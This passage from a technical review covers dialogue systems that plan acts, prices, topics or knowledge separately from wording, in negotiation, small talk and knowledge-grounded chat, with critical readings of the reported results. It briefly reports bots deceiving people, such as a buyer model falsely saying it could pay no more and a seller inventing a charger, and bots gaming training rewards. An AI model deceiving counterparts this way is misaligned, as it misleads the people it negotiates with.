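Reinforcement learning lets a developer choose a goal instead, and the Stanford researchers tried three. Utility rewards the agent for getting a good price for itself. It is 1 when the price equals the agent's own target (the listing price, for a seller) and 0 when the price is halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target. For the television, the halfway point is $233.50, so the $225 deal gives the buyer a utility of about 0.2 and the seller −0.2. Fairness rewards a small gap between the two utilities, and length rewards a long conversation. Under all three,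 the reward is −1 if the negotiation ends without a deal.

After each simulated conversation, training adjusts the manager's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(r - b)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the average reward so far, and each $a_i$ is one choice the system made. If a conversation's reward is above $b$, the update makes all the system's choices in it more likely. When the choices are words, as in an end-to-end model, a good price also reinforces every phrase that happened to precede it. With dialogue acts as the choices, the update can change what the system proposes without changing the generator. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) tested latent actions as an alternative on the item-splitting game.

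The third way combines a learned manager with a hand-written rule. The manager predicts only the kind of act, such as counter, and the rule supplies the price. The rule splits the difference between the two sides' current prices, accepts any offer at or above the seller's bottom line and rejects anything lower. For the television, the first counter-offer would be $212.50, halfway between $150 and $275. A developer can work out in advance what such a rule will do, including its mistakes. For example, if the buyer just repeated $150, the next counter-offer would be $181.25, which is below the bottom line. The developer could prevent this by adding one line of code to set a floor.

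### What people thought of the bots

The researchers put nine systems online and had crowd workers bargain with them or with each other. The workers then rated how reasonable and human their partner's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results on CraigslistBargain, where the best fairness score is 0.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Chats with a deal | Utility | Fairness | Messages per chat |
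|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.14 | 10.2 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.64 | 7.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.12 | 14.0 |
| Learned acts, price rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.46 | 11.4 |
| Trained for utility, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.5 |
| Trained for utility, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 6.7 |
| Trained for fairness, words | 1.8 | 75% | −0.62 | −1.24 | 9.4 |
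| Trained for fairness, acts | 3.0 | 68% | −0.28 | −0.56 | 7.1 |
| Trained for length, words | 1.9 | 85% | −0.79 | −1.58 | 13.8 |
| Trained for length, acts | 3.0 | 40% | 0.89 | −1.78 | 11.8 |

When the bots were trained only by imitation, planning made little difference to how human they seemed. The act model's score of 3.3 was not significantly higher than the word model's 3.0, and on the item-splitting game the word model scored higher, 3.8 to 3.2. The act model bargained harder, while the word model often agreed too soon, probably because "deal" and "I can do that" are common in the training conversations.

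Reinforcement learning lowered the word models' human-likeness scores to between 1.7 and 1.9, while the act models' scores stayed between 2.8 and 3.0. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the utility-trained word model's output. It usually opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. In the word models trained for fairness and length, the three most common sentences accounted for every message.

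The act models could still get stuck in their choice of acts. In one chat, the length-trained act model was trying to buy a fitness tracker listed at $60. It asked for $36 three times in different words, then made a formal offer of $36, although the seller had come down to $50. Each message looked normal on its own, but a log of the acts would show the repeated price, and a developer could write a rule against repeating it.

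### Checking the claims against the results

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* concludes that the act models optimise their rewards while remaining reasonably human-like. The results support the claim about human-likeness better than the claim about rewards. Training the act model for fairness lowered its fairness score with people from −0.12 to −0.56 and led to fewer deals. In the item-splitting game, the same training lowered the fairness score from −0.2 to −1.2, although the share of chats with a deal rose from 67% to 77%. The act model trained for longer chats had shorter ones than the act model that only imitated people (11.8 messages against 14.0). The same goal did lengthen the word model's chats, from 7.8 messages to 13.8, but the model achieved this by repeating itself.

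In all ten rows of the table, the fairness score is exactly minus twice the absolute value of the average utility. This suggests that the researchers calculated fairness from the average utility instead of averaging the unfairness of individual deals. If so, a bot that overcharged one person and undercharged the next could get a perfect fairness score.

Training for utility produced excellent prices when people accepted them, but the act model trained this way reached a deal in only 22% of its chats. Its average utility of 1.00 must exclude the other 78%, since no ordinary price could offset so many failures. The training reward counted each failure as −1, and by that measure the model's average reward was 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78, or −0.56 per chat. The same calculation gives −0.11 for the act model that only imitated people, so reinforcement learning made the act model worse, with human partners,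 at what it was trained to do. The average was −0.38 for the utility-trained word model and −0.08 for the act model with the price rule.

The bot with the price rule had the highest human-likeness of any bot, a positive utility and the best reward in this calculation. But it reached fewer deals than the plain act model, and its deals were less even because they favoured the bot.

The act models and word models also differed in more than planning. The act models retrieved sentences that people had written, while the word models composed their own. Retrieved sentences stay grammatical however badly the manager learns, and sampling from several matches adds variety. None of the nine systems combined planned acts with a generator that composes its own sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of retrieval. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also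 left out the rounds of imitation that Lewis and colleagues had used, at least on the item-splitting game. This removed the word models' main protection against degenerating language. Planning still deserves some of the credit, because it separates strategy from wording, and a system needs that separation to train its strategy alone.

### The partner in the simulator

The low agreement rates had the same cause as in Lewis and colleagues' game. The Stanford managers were trained over 5,000 conversations against a fixed model that imitated human negotiators. That model had learned from conversations between people, which contain few examples of how someone responds to a partner who refuses to move, and it often agreed after a few turns of insistence. Training therefore rewarded insistence, but people in the evaluation got annoyed and left. An explicit plan does not correct this, because the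 planner learns from the faulty partner. It does make the correction easier, because a developer who knows that small concessions work better than stubbornness can write that into the price rule.

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) showed how much the result depends on the partner. They had the Stanford bots sell to five automated buyers, all based on bots from the same project. The utility-trained seller closed every deal at the full listing price with two of them, the buyer trained for fairness and the buyer trained for length. With the other three, it closed 0%, 1% and 11% of its negotiations. The fairness-trained seller never reached a deal with the fairness-trained buyer. The Stanford researchers had noticed that their fairness-trained seller tended to wait for the buyer to name a price, so the two bots may have waited for each other.

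CHAI uses recorded human conversations, rather than a simulated partner, to train a scoring network that estimates how well a negotiation will end after a given reply. GPT-2 drafts five messages with blanks for prices, and the system draws five candidate prices, each between 70% and 100% of the previous offer. The network scores all 25 combinations, and the system samples one, favouring high scores. The price is still a separate number that a developer can read or limit, but CHAI doesn't need the hand-designed acts. Against the automated buyers, its best version closed 88.7% of deals, compared with 80.4% for the length-trained Stanford bot, at nearly the same average revenue.

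In a trial with 16 people, CHAI scored 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness. The utility-trained Stanford bot scored 2.13, lower than the 2.8 in the original study. One reason was that it answered questions poorly. When a buyer asked when he could view a flat, the bot replied with a garbled phrase about the flat's location, and when he asked what the utilities cost, it replied "yes they are". An inform act was the right choice both times, so the plan would have looked correct in a log. CHAI answered such questions more fluently but not always truthfully. It told a buyer that a phone came with a charger, which the advertisement did not mention. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not encourage the system to tell the truth.

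*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models negotiate, applies the separation to the simulated partner. A simulator first sets the partner's action and price. A language model then puts them into words, under instructions to repeat the exact price and add no new information. This lets the wording vary while the researchers control how the partner bargains.

### Language models that bargain

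Large language models made the parser and the sentence database unnecessary. *AgreeMate* (2024) keeps the Stanford acts but has one language model read the messages, choose one of eleven acts and write the reply. *FishBargain* (2025), an assistant for sellers on online flea markets, also has a language model choose an act before writing the reply. Its developers found that the model used similar phrases whenever it repeated an act, so the system picks a sales technique at random to vary the wording.

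Leaving the price to the model can produce odd bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested models that write a message and an offer together in negotiations over a house. Most of the buyers stuck to the same $225,000 anchor whether their position was strong or weak. A planner that calculates prices can avoid this, but it needs a good formula. OG-Narrator, a method from 2024, sets a buyer's offers by a fixed schedule that starts at half the budget, and a language model only puts them into words. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) compared it with models that reasoned about each offer and chose their own price. OG-Narrator scored lower in seven of ten comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the schedule, which ignores what the seller does and can drag out a negotiation until it fails.

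Their own method, in which the model estimates the seller's costs and revises the estimate as the seller responds, won all ten comparisons. But unlike the other two methods, it received feedback from the same formula that scored the results. *ASTRA* (2025) handles negotiations over several issues, using a solver outside the language model to calculate the best offer at each turn rather than fixing the offers in advance.

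*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), published by the same group a year later, describes a buyer run by GPT-4o-mini that offered $480, then $475 and $450, and finally agreed to $480. Human buyers normally raise their offers as they go. If the system had stored each planned price, a simple rule could also have caught this mistake by blocking any offer lower than the previous one.

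The opposite approach is to train the language model to negotiate without an outside planner. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that external price calculators take strategic decisions away from the model. Their buyer, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, writes private reasoning, a message and a price in a separate tag, and reinforcement learning adjusts all three. The reward is the share of the possible savings that the buyer captures, or −1 if it exceeds its budget and 0 if the two sides fail to agree.

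Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and many negotiations ended in deadlock. This time the simulated seller held firm, because the training software did not let it sell below cost. The buyer moderated its offers and then learned to bargain hard without losing the deal. On new products, its average reward rose from 0.01 before training to 0.77, and it reached a deal 92% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest untrained model in the comparison, scored 0.40. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer still scored highest, but its reward fell to 0.41 and its deal rate to 75%. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) used a similar method to train a seller and cut its rate of below-cost sales from 14.8% to zero.

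These results weaken the argument that reinforcement learning on words must ruin the language, at least for models that start with a much better command of it than the networks of 2017 and 2018 had. But Liu and colleagues tested with other language models as partners. The two earlier projects also looked successful at that stage, and their problems appeared when people took part.

Even when price and wording are separate, both can affect the outcome. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) re-ran its supply-chain negotiations without messages, so the models exchanged only numbers. Each company's models still divided the gains in their characteristic ways, which suggests that much of the strategy was in the offers. The messages reduced the buyer's advantage with some OpenAI models and increased it with some of Google's Gemini models. An operator who fixes the price therefore controls much of the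 negotiation, but not all of it.

The wording also needs its own checks. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product but offered $30 and falsely told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted. Software can check the $30 against the budget because the price is in its own tag, but that check would not catch the false claim.

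## Open conversation planned by act, topic and emotion

Designers of booking or bargaining systems can take the contents of a reply plan from the task. A hotel database has columns for area and price, so the belief state has slots for them, and a bargaining plan can include an offer. Small talk has no database or offer to draw on, so designers have to decide for themselves which features of a reply are worth planning. They also can't check the choice against an outcome, because a joke about the weather and a question about someone's job may be equally good replies to the same message.

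Four research groups planned replies in different ways. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) planned whether the reply should stay on the current subject or switch to a new one, and whether it should state, ask or answer something. In *Learning to Plan and Realize Separately for Open-Ended Dialogue Systems*, Santhanam, Cheng and colleagues (2020) planned what the speaker requests and how they justify it. In *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems*, Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020) wrote a separate plan entry for each sentence of the reply. Zheng and colleagues, discussed in the first section, planned emotions, dialogue acts and topic words.

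Suppose a user writes, "I'm back from a week in Wales. It rained every day." For each vocabulary, the table shows an invented plan and a reply that would follow it.

| What the designers plan | Plan | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and form | switch subject, question | "When do you start your new job?" |
| Requests | GIVE [send [your photos]] | "Will you send me your photos?" |
| Each sentence in turn | 1: feedback; 2: yes-or-no question, topic books | "Oh, bad luck. Did you get any reading done?" |
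| Emotion, act and topic words | sadness; inform; rain, holiday | "Rain ruined my last holiday too." |

Xu, Wu and Wu based their vocabulary on how people chat. Three native speakers labelled 500 conversations from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum. In 78% of the conversations someone changed the subject at least once, and people stayed with one subject for 3.4 turns on average. Conversations with a change of subject were longer (8.4 turns against 7), which the researchers took as a sign that switching keeps a chat going. But longer conversations have more chances to change subject, so their length may partly explain the switching.

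Santhanam and colleagues rejected labels such as "statement" and "question" because each covers too many possible sentences to guide the wording. Their plans name an action and its object under one of four headings. GIVE and PERFORM mark requests, while GAIN and LOSE mark the benefits and losses that support them. These headings suit their data, in which crowd workers persuade each other to donate to charity or try to extract information in a customer-service setting. When the labelling program finds neither a request nor a justification, the plan is just RESPOND, which gives the generator almost no guidance. RESPOND makes up 29% of the labels in the charity conversations and 52% in the customer-service ones, and it would probably be even more common between friends who want nothing from each other.

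Hedayatnia and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, wanted to control the order of sentences in a reply. A chatbot with an interesting fact about American football may state it immediately after a user's remark about cold benches. If the plan is feedback, statement, question, statement, the bot first agrees that cold benches are unpleasant, then asks whether the user follows the sport, and then offers the fact. The generator writes one sentence at a time, adding each to the conversation before starting the next. Each entry in the plan can also contain a topic and a sentence of knowledge. The next section covers plans of this kind.

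### Labels from software

All four groups had too much text to label by hand, so they used software to label most or all of it. Xu, Wu and Wu trained a classifier on 400 of their labelled conversations and ran it on 9 million others. On test conversations it chose the right act 70.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common act, a statement on the current subject, would have been right about 56% of the time. If the same error rate held throughout, about 20 million of the 69 million utterances in the training data had the wrong label.

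The classifier was trained on labels from people who often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. An example from the finished system suggests why. A person turned down a lunch invitation because he was on holiday. Under a plan to switch the subject, the system asked what he was going to do on his holiday. When the researchers had it write a question on the current subject instead, it asked whether he was already on holiday. Most readers would struggle to say which question changes the subject.

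The other labels were no more accurate. Hedayatnia and colleagues used an existing tagger, which found 59% of the acts that people identified in 100 turns. Santhanam and colleagues extracted requests with a program that had a precision of 69%. Zheng and colleagues' act classifier was 85% accurate on its own test data, much better than their emotion classifier. When people labelled 1,000 sentences from the chats, they agreed with 89% of the act labels and 78% of the emotion labels.

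Wrong labels weaken control as well as measurement. If a tenth of the training sentences labeled "question" are really statements, a generator that learns its data perfectly will write a statement a tenth of the time when the plan calls for a question.

### How often the reply follows the plan

Xu, Wu and Wu ran something close to an override test, imposing each act in turn on the test conversations and comparing the replies. Statements meant to switch the subject averaged 8.2 words, and 17% of their words had not appeared in the conversation, compared with 5.6 words and 9% for statements meant to stay on the subject. The act therefore changed the replies in the expected direction, but Xu, Wu and Wu didn't measure adherence, and these figures don't show how often the subject really changed. Santhanam and colleagues list ignored plans among their system's typical faults but don't give a rate.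 In one case, the plan was to ask for a billing date and names, and the generator wrote, "Okay, thanks!"

Hedayatnia and colleagues counted by hand how often their generators followed the plan. Given plans extracted from the human replies, the generator that followed them most closely carried out 80.6% of the acts and used 52.1% of the knowledge sentences. A generator that received no acts, but wrote as many sentences as the human had, still matched 59.4% of the acts, probably because most sentences in the data are statements. Giving a generator the acts therefore added only about 21 percentage points.

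For their trials with human judges, they used a different version of the generator, which also took the acts of earlier turns as input. It had the best perplexity of all the versions they tested, meaning it predicted human replies most accurately, but it carried out only 68.1% of the acts, the lowest share of the six versions that received them. Choosing a generator by perplexity alone would therefore have given a developer the least control over the acts in its replies.

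When Zheng and colleagues gave their generator plans taken from the human replies, it followed the topic words best (about 92%) and the emotions worst (an F1 of about 70, against 90 for acts). This is partly because a topic word is itself part of the reply, so the generator only has to copy it, and a text search can confirm that it did. An act is usually visible in the text too, for example as a question mark. But an emotion has no fixed wording, and "It rained again" could be sad, angry or amused.

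The labels also lower the emotion score. Zheng and colleagues' model is also trained to label the emotion and act of each user message. Even with the actual message to read, it scored only 78 for emotions against the classifier's labels, compared with 93 for acts. Those scores are a rough guide to how well any model trained on these labels could match them. The generator scored about 8 points lower for emotions and 3 points lower for acts. Most of the 20-point gap between its act and emotion scores therefore seems to come from unreliable labels, and only a few points from the generator not following the requested act or emotion. The comparison is rough, since a generator can choose unusually clear wording that is easier to classify.

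### Whether the plans improve the conversation

A generator that follows its plan reliably is little use if the planner chooses badly. Hedayatnia and colleagues showed this by running several planners with the same generator. Their best planner was a hand-written decision tree that chose acts based on the last act and whether the bot had found new knowledge to share. Judges preferred its replies to those of a model without act plans in 40.8% of comparisons and the other model's replies in 28.9%, with the rest undecided. When a neural network trained on the same conversations chose the acts, judges preferred the model without act plans, by 39.2% to 25.1%. The researchers suspect that the training data contained so many statements that the network learned little about the other acts. Hand-written rules had also beaten a learned planner on MultiWOZ. Judges still preferred human replies to those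 planned by the decision tree, by 48% to 16.7%.

Santhanam and colleagues also kept the writing component the same and varied the plans. Thirty crowd workers ranked four replies to each of 60 messages, so a lower average rank is better.

| Source of the plan | Appropriateness | Quality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 2.54 | 2.61 | 2.58 |
| Program that extracts requests | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
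| First learned planner | 2.34 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Second learned planner | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.51 |

The researchers conclude that planning beats end-to-end generation on all three ratings. That is true of the first learned planner, but the second scored slightly lower on appropriateness than generation without a plan, and most of the differences are small for a sample of 60 messages. The program's plans apparently come from the human reply, which makes them oracle plans. On the customer-service data they raised BLEU from 0.07 to 0.18, but the judges ranked the resulting replies barely higher than those written without a plan. Often the program had found no request and produced RESPOND, and the generator then wrote a generic reply.

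Zheng and colleagues had judges rate 400 replies from each system on a three-point scale. The planned replies scored 2.20 for relevance and 2.07 for informativeness. The same GPT-2 model without plans scored 2.13 and 1.95 when the researchers forced it to write replies of a similar minimum length. The two systems' replies were almost equally engaging (1.94 against 1.93).

Much of the benefit depended on a rule requiring the planner to name some topic words. Without it, BLEU-2 fell from 6.2 to 5.3, the same as without any planning. A second rule stops the planner from repeating a topic word. The researchers couldn't safely apply this rule to the reply itself, because a grammatical sentence may need a phrase like "of the" twice. Such rules are easier to write for a short list of topics than for free text, so a plan is useful even when nobody edits it by hand.

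Xu, Wu and Wu also tried to train the planner to produce longer conversations. They had two copies of the system chat with each other and rewarded acts that led to long and relevant exchanges. Like the Stanford researchers with their bargaining bots, they left the generator unchanged so that its language would not degenerate. Five people held 100 conversations with each bot. The average length rose from 5.2 turns to 5.6, while an end-to-end model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 4.5.

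Although its conversations were longer, the bot also gave more bad replies. In a separate test on fixed conversations, the share of replies that judges considered nonsensical, irrelevant or ungrammatical rose from 28% to 34%, though the share they found informative and interesting also rose, from 24% to 27%. The bot had also learned to change the subject more often, and the share of simulated conversations with at least one switch rose from 65% to 94%. The simulator ended a conversation when a bot repeated itself, and changing the subject is an easy way to avoid repetition. A developer could limit the switching with a rule against two switches in a row.

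### Telling a language model which strategy to use

With large language models, developers no longer have to train a generator on labelled acts. *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (2023) replaces the labels with plain-language descriptions. In its persuasion task, a bot asks for donations to the charity Save the Children. The prompt contains background on the charity and the conversation so far, with a description of the intention beside each of the persuader's turns. "Emotional appeal", for example, becomes an instruction to make an argument that stirs the other person's feelings. The same method works with strategies for emotional support. The strategies still come from earlier datasets labelled by people, but a developer can add a new one by writing a definition instead of labelling thousands of sentences and retraining. She can also override the plan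 by replacing one description with another.

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) argues against leaving the choice of strategy to the language model. Models trained to follow instructions tend to go along with whatever the user wants, which is a problem when the bot has a goal of its own. The paper's system, PPDPP, adds a second language model as a planner, which predicts the strategy for the next turn, and the main model writes the reply. Developers first train the planner on conversations in which people have labelled the strategies. They can retrain it without changing the main model, which is useful when another company owns that model. The paper reports that PPDPP reached its conversational goals more effectively and efficiently than earlier systems built on language models.

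A single model can also both plan the reply and write it. *COOPER* (2023) includes a prompt that has a language model assess how far an emotional-support conversation has come in three respects: identifying the person's problem, comforting the person, and helping with steps to change the situation. The model then chooses which to pursue and writes the reply. Suppose a user has just lost her job and the model chooses to suggest next steps when she needs comfort. A developer can read that choice, but to change it, they have to stop the model before it writes the reply, edit the choice and let the model continue. The written assessment is also a form of chain of thought, and it may not reflect what produced the reply.

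A planner can plan more than one turn ahead if the conversation has a target. Wang, Lin and Li (2024), in *Target-constrained Bidirectional Planning for Generation of Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue*, gave their chatbot a target such as recommending the film *Dearest*. The system plans a path of actions and topics that leads to the target. In their example, it greets the user, asks a question, chats about the actor Bo Huang and then recommends the film. One network plans forward from the conversation so far, which helps the first step fit the user's last message, and a second plans backward from the target, which helps the path reach it. Training pushes the two networks towards the same path.

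The target turns small talk into a task, which makes the plan's vocabulary easier to define. But the operator sets the target, and a user who thinks she is chatting about an actor is being led to a recommendation. The stored path is the clearest evidence of this.

### Whether an instruction is enough

If a language model follows instructions reliably, developers might skip the planner and write a standing instruction such as "be warm and ask questions". Two studies from 2026 measured how reliably models follow instructions about how to reply.

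Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built SteerEval, a test with instructions at three levels of detail. A general instruction might be to express enthusiasm, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to include the word "hooray". They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 0 to 4. Google's Gemma-2-9B scored about 3 at all three levels on a combined measure of obeying the instruction, answering the question and writing fluently.

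The researchers' main finding is that control often gets worse as the target becomes more specific. This happens mainly with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model instead of its instructions. One such method's score fell from 2.76 at the most general level to 0.07 at the most specific.

In this test, all three models scored higher on expressing the requested sentiment (2.7 to 3.1) than on personality or features of language (2.1 to 2.6) when they received a general instruction and no examples. This fits the suspicion that unreliable labels held down Zheng and colleagues' emotion score, although the models and the scoring were different. Without examples, the models scored only 2.4 to 2.6 out of 4 on sentiment instructions that involved specific words, like the one about "hooray", even though a simple text search could check the result. Zheng and colleagues' much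 smaller model did well with its topic words, but those already suited the conversation, and an imposed "hooray" may not.

At Apple, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, as scored by another neural network. They borrowed a definition from control theory. Let $x$ be the opening of the conversation and $R(x)$ the set of formality scores that the model can reach from there with some request. The controllable set is then

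$$C_\alpha = \{\, s : \Pr_x[\, s \in R(x) \,] \ge 1 - \alpha \,\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a score $s$ belongs to the set if the model can reach it, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of openings. For example, if a model can reach a formality of 0.9 from 95 of 100 openings but 0.2 from only 60, the set includes 0.9 but not 0.2. The researchers estimated the set by sampling openings and requests, and derived how many samples they needed for a given level of confidence.

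After each story, an automatic message gave the model its score and repeated the target. None of the three models, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, could reach the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach it, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

Full control in this sense means only that some request produces each level of formality, and that request may name a different level. With examples, Qwen3-4B typically missed the requested score by 0.09. Without examples, the larger 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed by about 0.25, not much better than the average miss of 0.33 from choosing scores at random. Models also overshot, often making a story too informal after feedback that the previous one was too formal.

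The models did much better with some clearer requests than when asked to match a number on someone else's formality scale. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request. "Ask a question" is probably closer to that kind of request than to a formality of 0.35. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over from one setting to another, so developers would have to test their own lists of strategies.

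The leading models of 2026 are far larger than any in these two studies and probably follow instructions better. In the Apple tests, larger models could reach a wider range of formality, up to the largest size tried, although accuracy levelled off at a smaller size. SteerEval also used single messages and one instruction at a time. Neither study tested the kind of strategy a planner provides, which changes from turn to turn.

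The evidence suggests that a plain instruction can often replace the specially trained generator. It doesn't replace the planner, because a standing instruction leaves the decision at each turn to the model. Suppose a support bot instructed to "be warm and ask questions" gives practical advice to a user who has just lost her job. The developer can't tell whether the model chose advice as the response the user needed or failed to follow the instruction. If a planner had chosen a strategy for that turn, the developer could check it in the log. "Offer suggestions" would mean that the planner needs correcting, while "comfort the user" would mean that the model didn't follow the plan.

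## Replies built on a knowledge sentence or content plan

A strategy such as "comfort the user" or "ask a question" leaves the facts in a reply to the generator, and chat models often state false or unsupported claims as fact, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is retrieval, where software finds relevant documents for the model to read before it replies. But the model then has to find the useful part, connect it to the conversation and phrase it, all in one step. In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) note that such models sometimes merged parts of several documents into one false statement, or ignored the documents and wrote something generic.

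The K2R system (short for "knowledge to response") divides the work between two models. The knowledge model reads the conversation, searches Wikipedia and writes a plan, which is a sentence to base the reply on. The response model reads the conversation and the plan, then writes the reply.

K2R needed almost no new labeling. The researchers trained it on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one person could look things up and marked the sentence each reply was based on. For conversations without such marks, they used noun phrases from the human reply as labels, much as Zheng and colleagues did with topic words.

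Expert judges compared three systems on 100 replies each.

| System | Hallucinates | Knowledgeable | Consistent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64% | 32% | 65% | 52% |
| Retrieval and reply in one step | 16% | 94% | 81% | 66% |
| K2R, knowledge sentence first | 7% | 92% | 80% | 53% |

Retrieval accounted for most of the drop in hallucinations. Adding the separate knowledge sentence removed a further nine hallucinations per hundred replies, but 13 fewer replies were engaging. The samples were small, so either difference could be partly due to chance.

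Because the plan is ordinary text, the researchers could also replace the knowledge model with one trained to answer Google queries, without retraining either half. On its own, that model answered correctly 46.7% of the time, but in fragments such as "2014". K2R turned the fragments into sentences, and its replies contained the supplied answer 76% of the time. This rose to 96.8% when the researchers kept 30 candidate replies instead of three and chose the first that contained the answer.

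The filtered replies adhered closely to the supplied answers, but only 46.3% of them contained the right answer, so at least half repeated a supplied answer that did not match the reference. Crowd workers still judged K2R more knowledgeable than the question-answering model in 66% of comparisons, although it gave the right answer no more often. Most workers preferred its longer, more detailed replies.

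### Putting in a different sentence

In one test conversation about huskies as working dogs, K2R first generated a sentence about sled dog racing, then based its reply on it. The researchers replaced that sentence with a false one about companies like Starbucks using huskies to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic. The reply became, "Yes, they are used as delivery dogs by companies such as Starbucks."

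In another test, set in a fantasy game, the plan was only a word or phrase. In one example, a farmer was given the word "truck" and asked how he was. He replied that work had been hard with the truck not running. The response model made up the breakdown, which wasn't in the plan.

Adolphs and colleagues chose these examples themselves and don't report how often such replacements work. Their closest measurement is from the Google queries. When they replaced the predicted answers with the correct ones, 75.5% of the replies contained the correct answer, or 95.5% with the filter, about the same rates as for predicted answers. But a correct answer suits its question, so replacements as odd as the Starbucks sentence may fail more often.

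A response model that always follows its plan will also repeat a bad one. The researchers therefore trained a version whose reliance on the plan could be adjusted. They replaced some of the correct sentences with random ones and gave the model a number from 0 to 10 for how likely the sentence was to be correct. Word overlap (F1) between plan and reply was 66.8 at 10 and 37.9 at 0. The model had learned to ignore the sentence at 0, so the remaining overlap was probably mostly due to the plan and reply being about the same conversation.

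### BlenderBot 3 and its "look inside" view

*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022) added a step in which the model writes its own search query. Meta built on both designs for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to US adults on a public website in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot works.

The system first decides from the user's last message whether to search the internet. If so, it writes a query based on the whole conversation, and an ordinary search engine returns documents. It then copies out a relevant passage, the knowledge sentence, and writes the reply from that passage and the conversation. The researchers trained the copying step on passages taken word for word from documents, to discourage the model from making things up. One language model with up to 175 billion parameters performs every step except the search, and a code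 in its input selects the step. The system can also use notes about the user, such as "I have a black cat."

Visitors could click on a message to see the query, the document the bot had chosen and the passage it had taken from that document. A separate view listed what the bot had stored about them. These views showed much more than the reply alone, but not everything that shaped it. When writing the reply, the model also had access to the conversation and any facts it had learned in training, so a claim could come from those instead of the displayed passage.

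Paid testers had more control in a companion study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, by Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022). After a bad reply, testers chose whether the bot needed a better search query, better use of the search results or a better reply, and then supplied the correction. The bot had to use the new query or passage on its next turn.

### Tracing a false reply

Suppose a user who lives in Elmford, an invented town, asks when its railway museum opens on Sundays. The museum opens at 10, but the bot answers, "It opens at noon on Sundays." The table shows three ways this could happen.

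| Step | Bad query | Bad source | Reply that strays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | railway museum Sunday opening | Elmford railway museum Sunday opening | Elmford railway museum Sunday opening |
| Page | A museum in another town | An out-of-date listing | The museum's current website |
| Knowledge sentence | "The museum opens at noon on Sundays." | "The museum opens at noon on Sundays." | "On Sundays the museum opens at 10 and the café at noon." |
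| Repair | Add the town to the query | Replace or block the page | Check the reply against the sentence and rewrite it |

When the query or source is bad, the reply can follow its knowledge sentence exactly and still be wrong, so the developer has to check those earlier steps too. She can see in the log that the query is missing the town, but not that the listing is out of date, so she has to check the opening time elsewhere. The knowledge step can also copy the wrong sentence from the right page.

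Testers accepted 64.8% of replies from the largest BlenderBot 3. They blamed the search query for problems in 7.5% of replies, the use of the search results in 11.6% and the reply itself in 8.2%. They therefore attributed about 70% of these faults to steps before the model wrote its reply. But testers chose what they thought would help, which isn't always the cause of the fault. For example, they blamed the search query for problems in 11.9% of replies from the original BlenderBot, which could not search.

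Another test suggests that false or outdated pages also affected replies, though none of these categories isolates them. Shuster and colleagues asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without internet access, about topics in the news in July 2022. They edited the plan by rule, adding "news july 2022" to every query. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answers more up to date in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but more truthful in only 51%. BlenderBot 3 often copied from search results, including incorrect and outdated ones, while InstructGPT more often avoided false statements by offering no information.

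Separate steps made the system easier to repair. Xu, Ung and colleagues retrained SeeKeR, the model from *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, on the testers' corrections. Training on corrected replies raised the share of good replies from 49.3% to 52.2%, while training on corrected queries and passages raised it to 56.7%. The advantage over corrected replies was smaller with BlenderBot 2 (42.0% against 40.3%), which had no explicit knowledge sentence and so could make less use of corrected passages.

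### When a content plan does not help

A model given the right source sentence still has to fit it to the conversation. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, tested whether planning a reply's content helps with this. In one example, a user asks whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts, but the source sentence is about how long iguanas are. Repeating the source would be accurate but ignore the question, while answering the question would mean adding something the source does not support.

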